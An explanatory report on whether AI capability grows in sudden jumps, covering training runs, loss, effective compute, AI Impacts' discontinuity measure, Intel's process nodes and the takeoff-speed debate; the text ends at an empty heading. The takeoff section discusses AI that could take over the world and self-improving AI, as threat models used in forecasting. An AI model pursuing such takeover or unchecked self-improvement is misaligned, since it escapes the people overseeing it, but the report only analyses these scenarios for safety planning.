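# Large training runs and model generations as a source of sudden jumps in AI capability

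## Training runs, model generations and what counts as a jump

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known. Developers create each model through a training run, a computation in which a program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network performs well. A run often takes months and tens of thousands of specialised chips. Developers have tended to make new runs much bigger than old ones, and at times a new generation of models has been trained with about ten times as much computation as the previous one.

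People who work on AI safety care about this rhythm because, if ability arrives in large blocks, a new model could have dangerous skills that nobody saw in its predecessor, and the people who test and regulate AI would get little warning. Ability may instead grow steadily and only seem to arrive in blocks because outsiders see it on release days. Telling these apart requires some vocabulary, above all a definition of a jump, because two successive models can differ enormously and still both be on the trend.

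### How developers make a model

The developer first fixes the network's design, including its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what the model learns. These start at random values. In pre-training, software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the network. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training loop, in which the program scores those probabilities against the token that actually follows, then works back through the network and adjusts the parameters to make the true text more probable. After trillions of tokens, the developer has a base model.

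A base model continues text, which is not quite what customers want, so the developer trains it further. In this post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks, such as code that passes its tests. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pre-training supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness (the surrounding software through which a model runs code or opens files) lets the model apply it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the base model more credit, arguing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the industry's many other techniques mostly make use of an intelligence that pre-training has already produced. This may understate what those techniques contribute, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity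 As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's own figures as implying that nearly all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering.

During the run, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. If hardware fails, the run can resume from a checkpoint, and staff can also test checkpoints to see how the run is going. The developer releases the model after safety testing, and can do this in stages. According to OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model became available to selected organisations on the first day and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

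A model generation is all the models that share one new base model, usually a larger one. Version numbers don't reliably show where a generation begins. The tracking page *GPT-6* records that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as "a new base", although the model's name suggests a minor update.

### Pretraining loss

The number that pre-training pushes down is the loss, or log-perplexity: the model's average error in predicting the next token. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, it is

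ℓ = −(1/T) · Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2. The negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average, 1.54, is the loss. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, here 4.6, which means the model was about as unsure on average as someone choosing among four or five equally likely tokens. With logarithms to base 2 the same sum comes out in bits, and Greene shows that it is then the smallest number of bits in which anyone holding the model could store the text. This is why Pachocki can speak of training a predictor and training a compressor as one activity.

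Developers compute the loss on text held out of the training data, so that memorising does not help. Small differences in loss matter, because a fall of 0.1 means that the model gives the right token about 10% more probability, as a geometric average over the text.

Loss is a good measure of a base model but of little else. Mowshowitz points out that it leaves out post-training, and that it shifts when a developer changes the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) or the data, so figures from different companies are not comparable. It can also be a very misleading measure of usefulness. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of an extremely capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Because the model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite. A smooth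 fall in loss also need not bring a smooth rise in abilities, because a model may need to make many correct predictions in a row before it shows any success at a task.

### Why a run is hard to divide

A half-finished run gives a weaker model, partly because the network has been trained on only part of the text. Developers also usually plan the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, so that it shrinks towards the end of the run. The small final adjustments bring a good part of the improvement, and a checkpoint from the middle misses them. Developers can partly make up for this by copying the model and shrinking the copy's learning rate early, or by keeping the rate constant and averaging several checkpoints. Raschka has compared such methods in a separate post.

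Part of the reason companies wait for a run to finish is commercial. If a run uses ten times the compute of its predecessor, the checkpoint at the halfway mark has already used five times as much as the predecessor, which is 70% of the step on a logarithmic scale. A company could post-train, test and sell that checkpoint, but it would have to repeat the work for the finished model soon afterwards, so it has good reason to wait.

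A substantially larger model usually needs a new training run from the beginning, because the developer sets the number of parameters before training begins. Researchers do know some ways to enlarge a trained network, and training an existing one for longer also helps, with diminishing returns. A larger run needs much more compute, which researchers measure in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb allows six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶. Tripling both the parameters and the text multiplies the compute by nine.

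### Effective compute and overhang

Training compute has grown at a steady average rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a figure of about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4 for the same period, and its *Trends in AI* gives 5 for frontier language models since 2020. The rate over short periods is very uncertain, because companies disclose little and many of the figures for the biggest recent runs are outsiders' estimates. For 2022 to 2024, MacAskill and Moorhouse report a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year.

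Algorithms also improve, so the same amount of compute achieves more each year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means algorithmic efficiency grew about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated around three times a year by tracking how fast the cost of running open models at a given benchmark score fell, then dividing out the fall in hardware prices.

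Effective compute combines growth in compute with gains in algorithmic efficiency. It is the raw compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without the better algorithms. Multiplying the two growth rates gives an estimate of how fast it grows. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year.

Multiplying the two factors is convenient but somewhat unreliable. Threefold may be too low for recent algorithmic progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the least compute with which any model has matched a given capability score has been falling about 60-fold a year. But this measures how little compute followers need to catch up, and followers can learn from the leaders' models, so it would be a mistake to replace 3 with 60 when calculating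 progress for a frontier run. A more basic problem is that the two factors are not independent. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested innovations experimentally and found that most brought small gains, totalling less than tenfold. It attributes most of the past decade's improvement to innovations that help more in larger runs. If that is right, a big run gets algorithmic gains that a small one cannot, and a slowdown in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress.

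An overhang is compute, algorithms or data that a developer has accumulated between training runs but not yet put into a model. Larsen and colleagues use the word in connection with deliberate limits on AI. If training were limited, companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, which would create an algorithmic overhang. If a company moved its chips from capabilities research to other work, it would have a compute overhang, because it could move them back. Delaying releases leaves finished models unused, which is called a capability overhang. In each case, if the limit lapses or a company breaks it, progress could be very fast for a while and might return close to the original trend. A milder overhang can occur without any limit. Just before a new generation appears, the best model on the market is still the one built with the previous run's chips and methods, so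 the new release delivers all the improvements accumulated since then at once.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run future of AI, developed a way to measure sudden progress in any technology. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* takes a series of records, such as the longest bridge span at each date, and calculates the rate of progress up to the latest one. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years it would have taken to reach a new record at that rate, minus the years that actually passed. In the paper's example, the last record was 600 units and progress had been 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development reaches 800 units. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

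Because of this subtraction, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress in a day scores zero. This matters a great deal for AI, because a sudden advance that only makes up for a delay is not a discontinuity on this definition, however abrupt it looks at the time.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and one of 100 years or more as large. It calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judged that the old trend was clear and the new point clearly broke from it. Large robust jumps were uncommon, even among trends the project picked because they looked promising. Researchers also have to judge whether the past trend was linear or exponential, which changes the score. In the example, treating the 2 units a year as growth of a third of a percent a year reduces the 95 years to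 about 81. They must also decide when an old trend has ended. AI Impacts usually kept the expected rate unchanged after one surprising record, but after two in a row it started a new, faster trend at the third point.

This measure separates three kinds of change that all look like a leap on release day. An on-trend step is a large difference between successive models that only catches up with the existing trend, so it scores zero. An above-trend jump is a model clearly better than the earlier trend predicted for its date, and its score is the number of months or years by which it came early. A change of slope is a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Some events produce both a jump and a change of slope. When the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, took the airspeed record in 1956, it was 19 years ahead of trend, and the record then rose by 129 mph a year, compared with 16 mph a year before.

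In its early stages a change of slope is hard to distinguish from an above-trend jump. OpenAI's figures for its own base models are a live case. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluator METR, fit two straight lines to them: the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Imagine a model that arrives on the new line six months after the break. It has improved by 0.078, which would have taken three and a half years at the old rate, so it scores as a jump of three years. Two or three such models later, an analyst who follows AI Impacts' practice would redraw the trend, and the next model on the same line would score nothing. (The break itself is not beyond dispute. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact of measurement; Mowshowitz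 doubts it, but grants that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data.)

### A staircase with no discontinuity

Suppose a developer increases its training compute at exactly the historical rate of 4.5 times a year, but releases a model only when a run is ten times larger than the last. Each tenfold increase takes 18.4 months, or 1.53 years. Customers see nothing new during that time and then get a model trained with ten times the compute. On AI Impacts' measure, the discontinuity is zero, because the step represents 1.53 years of progress and 1.53 years have passed. Every later step also scores zero as long as the developer keeps to this schedule.

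If the developer also releases a model halfway through each interval, one tenfold step becomes two steps of about 3.2-fold, since 3.2 times 3.2 is roughly ten. Nothing about the underlying trend has changed. Adding algorithmic progress of threefold a year makes every step taller. Over 18.4 months algorithms gain a factor of 5.4, and the tenfold step in compute becomes a 54-fold step in effective compute. (Over exactly 18 months the product is nearer 50.)

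| Time between releases | Step in compute | Step in effective compute | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.4 months | 10× | 54× | 0 |
| 9.2 months | 3.2× | 7.3× | 0 |
| 3 months | 1.5× | 1.9× | 0 |

The discontinuities are zero only if the trend is treated as exponential. Suppose three successive runs, 1.5 years apart, have sizes of 1, 10 and 100. A straight line through the first two rises by 6 units a year, so the next 90 units would count as 15 years of progress made in 1.5 years, a discontinuity of 13.5 years. AI Impacts avoids this by treating upward-curving data as exponential when in doubt, and there is little doubt here, because training compute has grown exponentially and fairly regularly for more than a decade.

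A tenfold larger training run that was ready after 12 months, about six months early, would be an above-trend jump. AI Impacts would not have listed it, because even its ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity would require a run more than three million times larger than the trend predicted for its date. Thresholds that suit bridges and ships are much too coarse for a field that moves this fast, so months are a more sensible unit. Compute is also only an input, so a developer could be exactly on trend in FLOP and still produce a model whose capabilities were ahead of or behind trend.

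### Why an on-trend step can still matter for safety

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that its researchers cared about discontinuities because a large one would make it more plausible that a single party gains a decisive advantage, or that everything depends on one deployment. Distance from the trend is the right measure for those scenarios because, unless a system is well ahead of the trend, rivals on the trend would have comparable systems at about the same time.

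The size of each step also matters for safety work. Evaluators write tests that are hard for the models they have, companies tune their monitoring to the misbehaviour they have observed, and security teams prepare for attacks that current models can carry out. These preparations fit the last model released, and the trend line gives little help in adjusting them for the next one. If a new generation arrives every 18 months, the existing tests and defences were built around a model with a fifty-fourth of its effective compute. With quarterly releases, the ratio is about two. The trend is the same in both cases, but quarterly releases give people six chances to notice a problem and respond in the time that 18-month releases give them one. Actual release schedules have moved towards the shorter interval. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 topped its index of model capability for about a year after March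 2023, and that no later model has held the lead for much more than three months.

Institutions adjust more slowly than test suites. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that speeding up technology but not human procedures has the same effect as slowing the procedures down. Their example is the American approval of the first COVID vaccine. The Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and even in an emergency it held the decisive meeting almost a month after the trial results came out. A regulator this slow could perhaps keep up with yearly generations of AI models, but it would struggle if each generation called for new rules as soon as it appeared.

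Smaller steps do not entirely remove the difficulty, because even a modest gain can make models useful for something new. The programmer Willison (2026) felt this had happened with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two models from the end of 2025 that seemed to him only incrementally better but made it possible to tackle many harder coding problems. Forecasting from the regular trends in compute and loss may not help people prepare, because they need to know which particular abilities will appear. When OpenAI published its loss figures, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (comment reproduced by Mowshowitz).

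## Chip process nodes: discrete generations behind a smooth trend

Chipmakers have improved computer chips so regularly for half a century that people call the trend Moore's law, although each company advanced in large steps called process nodes. That makes chips a natural comparison for AI model generations. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore predicted that transistor density, the number of tiny switches on a given area of chip, would double about every two years.

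### What a process node is

A process node is one generation of chip manufacturing technology. It consists of the machines, materials and recipes for printing circuits on wafers (thin discs of silicon), and the rules for how small and how close together the parts of a circuit can be. Each node has a name in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), such as 14 nm or 10 nm.

A chipmaker cannot easily shrink its circuits by 3% this month and 3% the next, because the dimensions depend on one another. AnandTech's *Intel’s 10nm Cannon Lake Silicon Design* describes this in Intel's 10 nm node, where the fins that carry current through the transistors stand 34 nm apart, too close to print directly. The factory prints lines 136 nm apart, coats their sides and removes the originals, which leaves lines 68 nm apart. Repeating the process reduces the spacing to 34 nm and adds four production steps. The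 transistors' gates are 54 nm apart and one of the lowest layers of wiring has a spacing of 36 nm, so gates and wires line up only at intervals. Intel therefore drew its whole library of standard circuits twice. Changing one of these spacings slightly would mean reworking the others.

A node is also expensive and slow to prepare. In a 2017 essay reprinted in Pell's *Intel on Moore's Law*, Intel executive Stacy Smith put the cost of equipping a factory at about $7 billion, even when the building already exists. Smith added that Intel always worked three generations ahead, or seven to nine years. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips designed by other companies, including Nvidia's AI chips. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, with "no shortcuts" (remarks reproduced by the industry site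 SemiWiki).

Some of the equipment can be reused. TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm tools to 3 nm production, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. But a half-equipped production line makes no chips. In this respect a node is harder to divide than a training run, whose halfway checkpoint is at least a working model.

### The arithmetic of one node

By long convention, the number in each node's name is about 0.7 times the previous one, as in 90 nm, 65 nm, 45 nm and 32 nm. If every length in a circuit shrinks by that factor, its area shrinks to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 times the original, or about half, and density roughly doubles (1/0.49 ≈ 2.04).

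The names have since lost their physical meaning. Mark Bohr, who directed process architecture at Intel, complained in another essay that Pell reprints that some companies kept advancing the names with little or no gain in density. He wanted every company to publish a density calculated from two common circuits, a simple logic gate with two inputs (NAND) and a scan flip-flop, which stores one bit:

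density = 0.6 × (transistors in the NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in the flip-flop ÷ its area)

For Intel's 10 nm node, the two circuits have densities of 90.78 and 115.74 million transistors per square millimetre, so the result is 0.6 × 90.78 + 0.4 × 115.74 = 100.76. AnandTech gives Intel's figures for successive nodes:

| Intel node | Year | Density (millions of transistors per mm²) | Gain over previous node | Years since previous node |
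|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | 2006 | 2.08 | | |
| 45 nm | 2008 | 3.33 | 1.6× | 2 |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 7.11 | 2.1× | 2 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 16.5 | 2.3× | 2 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 44.67 | 2.7× | 2 |
| 10 nm | 2019 | 100.76 | 2.3× | 5 |

TechInsights' *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018), which examined a processor sold in a laptop, gives 100.8 for 10 nm. The formula overstates the density of whole chips because it covers only Intel's densest logic circuits. Intel said in 2017 that a design that filled 100 mm² at 45 nm would now fit into 7.6 mm², a 13-fold improvement over a period in which the table shows a 30-fold one. HotHardware's *Intel Details Cannonlake's Advanced 10nm FinFET Node* reports that chip area shrank to 0.62 of its previous value at both 32 nm and 22 nm, compared with an ideal of 0.5.

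### How steps become a slope

Part of the smoothness comes from companies changing nodes at different times. Suppose two companies each double their chip density every two years, one in even years and the other in odd years. If they take turns overtaking each other, the density of the best chip on the market rises by about 41% a year. If the second company only matches the first a year later, the average still rises every year, but the best chip doubles in density every two years and doesn't improve in between. Processors were closer to the second case for a long time. Intel had been among the first to market with every node since 180 nm, and in 2017 it claimed a lead of about three years. Its rivals' node changes therefore smoothed the industry average much more than they smoothed progress in the best chips.

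Better design smoothed the frontier. In Intel's "tick-tock" pattern, a tick moved an existing design to a new node, and the tock that followed introduced a new design on the same node. If a full cycle takes two years and doubles performance, with the tick and tock contributing equal factors, customers get two steps of about 1.41 times instead of one doubling.

The half-and-half split is fairly close to what happened. For *CPU DB*, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues at Stanford University collected data on 790 processors from 17 manufacturers, covering the 40 years to about 2012. To separate process from design, they estimated how fast an old processor would run if it were made on a newer node. They assumed that its clock speed would rise in inverse proportion to the time a basic logic gate needs to switch four copies of itself. They also assumed a bigger on-chip memory, four times the size for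 each doubling of clock speed, so that the chip would not spend more of its time waiting for data. Any remaining difference between the old and new chips must come from design and software. By this method, manufacturing and design had contributed almost equally to the growth in performance. Design and software alone had improved performance a hundredfold since the Intel 386 of 1985.

Some of that hundredfold gain came from compilers, the programs that translate software into machine instructions. They got better at one component of the standard benchmark, which raised its scores 18-fold on unchanged hardware. Even so, the broad result is convincing, and it helps explain why performance kept growing after clock speeds stalled around 2000. The data also show diminishing returns, which make each step smaller. With manufacturing differences removed, performance rose roughly as the number of transistors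 to the power 0.37, so doubling the transistors gave about 29% more speed, on top of any gain from faster transistors.

Production of a new node also starts slowly. A speck of dust or a faulty layer can ruin a chip, and the share of chips that work, called the yield, is low at first. In a simple model with randomly scattered defects, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the chip's area. With half a defect per square centimetre, about 70% of 0.7 cm² chips work, but only 29% of 2.5 cm² chips. Chipmakers therefore tend to begin with small chips. Intel's first 14 nm processors, in autumn 2014, were small low-power parts for thin devices (Cutress, 2019, *Intel's 10nm Cannon Lake and Core i3-8121U Deep Dive Review*). Mid-range laptop chips followed early in 2015, and the main desktop range that August. According to Intel (2016), 14 nm products passed half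 of its PC chip volume only in November 2015, more than a year after the first ones went on sale.

Chipmakers also sell intermediate versions of a node. The 28 nm half-node came between 32 nm and 22 nm, and with ideal scaling it would be about 1.3 times as dense as 32 nm. Intel's 14 nm+ process kept the same basic dimensions as 14 nm but let chips run 100 to 300 MHz faster.

Finally, buyers replace their machines gradually. If a fifth of computers are replaced each year, a chip twice as fast raises the average speed of all computers by only 20% in its first year. Old nodes also stay in production for a long time. Intel's *Form 10-K* for 2015 lists factories running 65, 45, 32, 22 and 14 nm processes at once. Both factors smooth the effect of chips on the economy, but a buyer who wants the fastest chip available still gets the full increase in speed.

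### Intel's late 10 nm node

The table's regular two-year intervals end at 14 nm. Cutress reports that Intel's 2015 roadmap listed the first 10 nm processors for the second quarter of 2016. At a conference in February 2015, Intel's engineers said they did not expect a repeat of the 14 nm delays. A year later, Intel told investors that it would use both 14 nm and 10 nm for longer, and it replaced tick-tock with a three-stage cycle: a new process, a new design, then an optimisation of both.

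In January 2017, Intel's chief executive held up a laptop that he said contained a 10 nm chip and promised shipments by the end of the year. At the same trade show in 2018, a senior executive briefly mentioned that Intel had shipped some. Journalists found the chip in a classroom laptop on sale in China. It had two cores, its graphics were disabled, and it ran at lower clock speeds than an almost equivalent 14 nm processor. Intel promised 10 nm notebooks in quantity for the end of 2019, about three and a half years behind its 2015 roadmap.

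Intel seems to have tried to do too much in one step. Aiming for 2.7 times the density of its latest 14 nm process, it introduced the double round of line-splitting, a new metal for the thinnest wires and a riskier position for the transistors' contacts. Cutress relays a report by the website SemiAccurate that fewer than 10% of the first chips worked, when Intel had expected 60% by then. The problems were hard to fix separately because adjusting one part of a process can spoil several others.

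Intel's 10 nm node is a negative discontinuity on AI Impacts' measure. Between 2006 and 2014, the density of Intel's chips doubled every 1.8 years. At that rate, the gain from 14 nm to 10 nm would have taken 2.1 years, but it took five, so its score is about minus 2.9 years.

Buyers noticed much less than this suggests. Intel sold five rounds of 14 nm desktop processors and kept improving them, eventually reaching eight cores and 5 GHz. (The last version was less dense than the first, because Intel had loosened the spacing to get more speed.) Meanwhile, TSMC was producing 7 nm chips in volume by 2018. AnandTech compares nodes by multiplying gate spacing by wire spacing, which gives 2,160 nm² for TSMC's 7 nm and 2,376 nm² for Intel's 10 nm. The measure ignores some of Intel's space-saving techniques, so it is safer to call the two nodes roughly equal than to call TSMC's denser. But TSMC's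 node was working, and Intel had lost its three-year lead. The industry's trend continued because TSMC was close enough to take over, which it might not have been if Intel's lead had been six years.

### Chip making in 2026

TSMC now sets the pace for new nodes, and the gains from each one have become smaller. *the pace of progress 4 years later*, a retrospective on a late-2021 essay about Moore's law, found that chip density was below its long-run trend, though not much further below than it had often been just before a major node. The 3 nm node of 2023 had raised the density of the densest chips by only about 35%. On-chip memory density was improving even more slowly, with a gain of just under 20% expected from the 2 nm generation. The industry's shared roadmap had also delayed one wire-spacing target from 2028 to 2033.

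The 2 nm generation is in full production. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC’s 2nm Production Is In Full Swing*, reported in July that one plant had reached 20,000 wafers a month. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) describes the next steps TSMC presented in Munich in November. A16, which moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, is due to enter volume production around the end of the year. It offers up to 10% more speed or 20% less power than TSMC's improved 2 nm process, and its first customer is reportedly Nvidia. The next full node, A14, should follow in 2028 with up to 14% more speed or 23% less power than the same 2 nm process, and TSMC plans two further processes for 2029.

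Older nodes also remain important. TSMC plans to open new 3 nm production lines in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028, five or six years after the node first appeared. AI chips have improved far faster than transistor density, partly because designers have devoted more of each chip to the arithmetic that neural networks use.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison with chips explains fairly well how large steps can produce a smooth curve. AI developers release models at different times and overtake one another every few months, which smooths the frontier more than Intel's rivals did while they trailed Intel. Post-training improves an existing base model much as a tock improved chips on an existing node. New hardware also reaches AI gradually. Epoch AI found that each major AI chip design since Nvidia's V100 had been used to train an average of 9.3 frontier models,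 so one better chip contributes to a series of runs. According to Epoch AI (2026), the frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. As with processors, though, a straight line through several companies' best models can hide large steps at any one company.

Slow production and slow replacement protect people much less in AI than in chip making. Intel needed more than a year to move half of its PC chips to 14 nm because it had to raise yields and convert factories. A finished AI model is a file, and every copy works as well as the first. Its developer can release it to millions of users within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, if there are enough chips to run it. A developer can choose a slower release, but the technology doesn't force one the way yields do in chip making.

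Chip nodes differ most from AI model generations in how much people know beforehand. For years the chip industry coordinated its suppliers through a shared document, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which listed coming nodes and their expected dates. Intel paid for research at ASML, the Dutch company that makes chip-printing machines, years before it could use the results. The dates were often wrong, but engineers had a good idea of what a node would do when it arrived. Intel's 10 nm process was more than three years late but had almost exactly the density Intel had announced. Its disappointing speed was no surprise either, since Intel's charts from 2017 showed the first two versions of 10 nm trailing the best 14 nm transistors.

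With a new base model, unlike a new chip node, the finishing date is fairly predictable but the particular abilities are not. A processor on a new node mostly runs the same programs as its predecessor, faster or on less power, so buyers can plan around a few published percentages for speed and power. AMD, which designs processors that TSMC makes, is reportedly already considering the A14 node for a future server chip, two years before the node enters production.

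## The dispute over lumpy progress, 2008 to 2021

People worried about AI wanted to know whether they could predict roughly what the next generation of systems would do, as engineers can with chips. They argued about this for more than a decade before there were enough large language models to measure, so they reasoned from economics, human evolution and the history of other inventions.

### A few large insights or many small ones

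In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on a blog. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) recounts, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and each advance helps with the next. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built something like a human mind, more computing power and the AI's own discoveries would make it vastly superhuman within a few hours to a few years.

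The dispute was partly over how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes from each insight. A thousandfold improvement could come from three insights that each multiply performance by ten, or from a hundred that each add about 7%. A team that kept one insight secret would be ten times better than its rivals in the first case, but only about 7% better in the second. Hanson saw intelligence as messy and made of many parts, which would put AI closer to the second case.

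AI Impacts later examined the case for a few large insights, which it called "one algorithm". The argument is that if intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers might work it out in a step or two, each bringing an enormous gain. In support, evolution seems to have found it fairly quickly, and the kinds of thinking needed to play the board game Go might be nearly all that many other intellectual tasks require. AI Impacts thought this argument weak, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. It also doubted that extra hardware alone would cause a jump. If bigger computers bring outsized gains, developers should already be using very big ones, unless the opportunity has only just appeared. A new algorithm could create that opportunity, so an insight would matter most if a lot of compute were available but unused.

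Many small improvements can also add up to a sudden effect if they cross a threshold. Boats, for example, can improve for years before one can reach the next island. Yudkowsky uses the comparison of a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones. Over 10,000 generations, a burst of neutrons shrinks about 22,000-fold if *k* is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if *k* is 1.001. After a small improvement, an AI that helps to design better AI might likewise go from gains that fizzle out to explosive growth.

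Astral Codex Ten doubts the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, since nothing in AI research corresponds to losing neutrons. Any AI that could keep improving itself would count as past the threshold, however slowly it worked. AI research also combines human and machine labour. AI should be able to make a breakthrough with a thousandth of an hour of human help before it can make one with none, so removing the last bit of help may change little.

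AI Impacts's more general answer is that people invest in reaching valuable thresholds. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets flew faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then pay up to nearly a hundred times more to build one. The first such gun might be a big jump in bullet speed but only a small improvement in usefulness per dollar, because its cost would have risen almost as much as its usefulness. AI Impacts admits that this is mostly theory. Its one supporting case is nuclear weapons, which were a huge advance in explosive power per kilogram but not clearly in explosive power per dollar. This is little comfort for safety, because the danger a bomb poses to a city doesn't depend on its explosive power per dollar.

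### Jumps in 38 technology trends

AI Impacts also looked for jumps in 38 historical trends across about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs, and scored each new record by how many years ahead of trend it came. It found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of the trends. In total, 63 events produced 88 such jumps, but only ten events produced a robust jump of at least a century. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead in message speed.

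Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large robust jump, which establishes that such jumps happen. The share is probably lower for technologies in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

The results are perhaps more informative about where jumps occur. AI Impacts sorted its trends by what they measured. Some tracked features, which are desirable but fall well short of the purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship. Others tracked performance, which comes close to that purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day.

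| What the trend measured | Trends | Trends with a jump of ten years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 13 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 |
| Performance of a product | 6 | 2 |
| Other | 8 | 1 |

Jumps were less common in the things people were directly trying to improve, as the argument about guns predicts. But AI Impacts studied only six performance trends, and several of its feature trends overlap because it measured the heights of tall structures in more than one way.

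The choice of trend line can greatly change a score. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster. AI Impacts also excludes cases in which a measure first rises from zero, and some people expect the first truly general AI to be one of these. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability would also show up in some older, broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

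The evidence that AI progress is smooth is weaker than it looks, partly because the ten-year threshold misses smaller jumps. AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, but elsewhere it describes a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years. It also found no ten-year jump from AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, but it had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

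### Christiano's six-month test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued for the gradualist view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten, so even a slow takeoff would involve much faster growth than today's.

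Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first because it is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world nearly as much. He therefore expects people to see very powerful AI before overwhelmingly powerful AI, probably by years.

A model can go from useless to impressive in days of training, which seems to weaken this argument. Christiano replied that how quickly a model improves during a single run is almost irrelevant to takeoff. He argued that takeoff depends on how much better the finished system is than the one its developers could have trained six months earlier. If it is only somewhat better, the world could already have had something nearly as good.

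He expected that someone would already have trained the earlier system because doing so would be profitable. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, an investor could have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in those six months.

Christiano's test distinguishes the speed of training from the gap between systems, but a developer can pass it even when there is a large gap between the models it actually trains. At the growth rate assumed earlier, six months of progress multiply effective compute by about 3.7. The developer in the earlier example, whose releases each increase effective compute 54-fold, could still pass because it could have trained a model in between. Whether anyone trains that model depends on competition. With several rich rivals, the profit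 motive is probably strong enough for one of them to train it. If there is one clear leader, or if runs become too expensive to repeat every few months, the intermediate model may never exist.

A related worry is that whoever finds the right AI design might have enough hardware to run vast numbers of copies at once, because searching for a good design takes more computation than training one system, which takes more than running it. AI Impacts replied that the copies would replace copies of slightly worse software, as a new audio player replaces an older one. Copying can amplify a jump that has already happened, but it is hard to see how copying could cause one.

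### New systems on steeper curves

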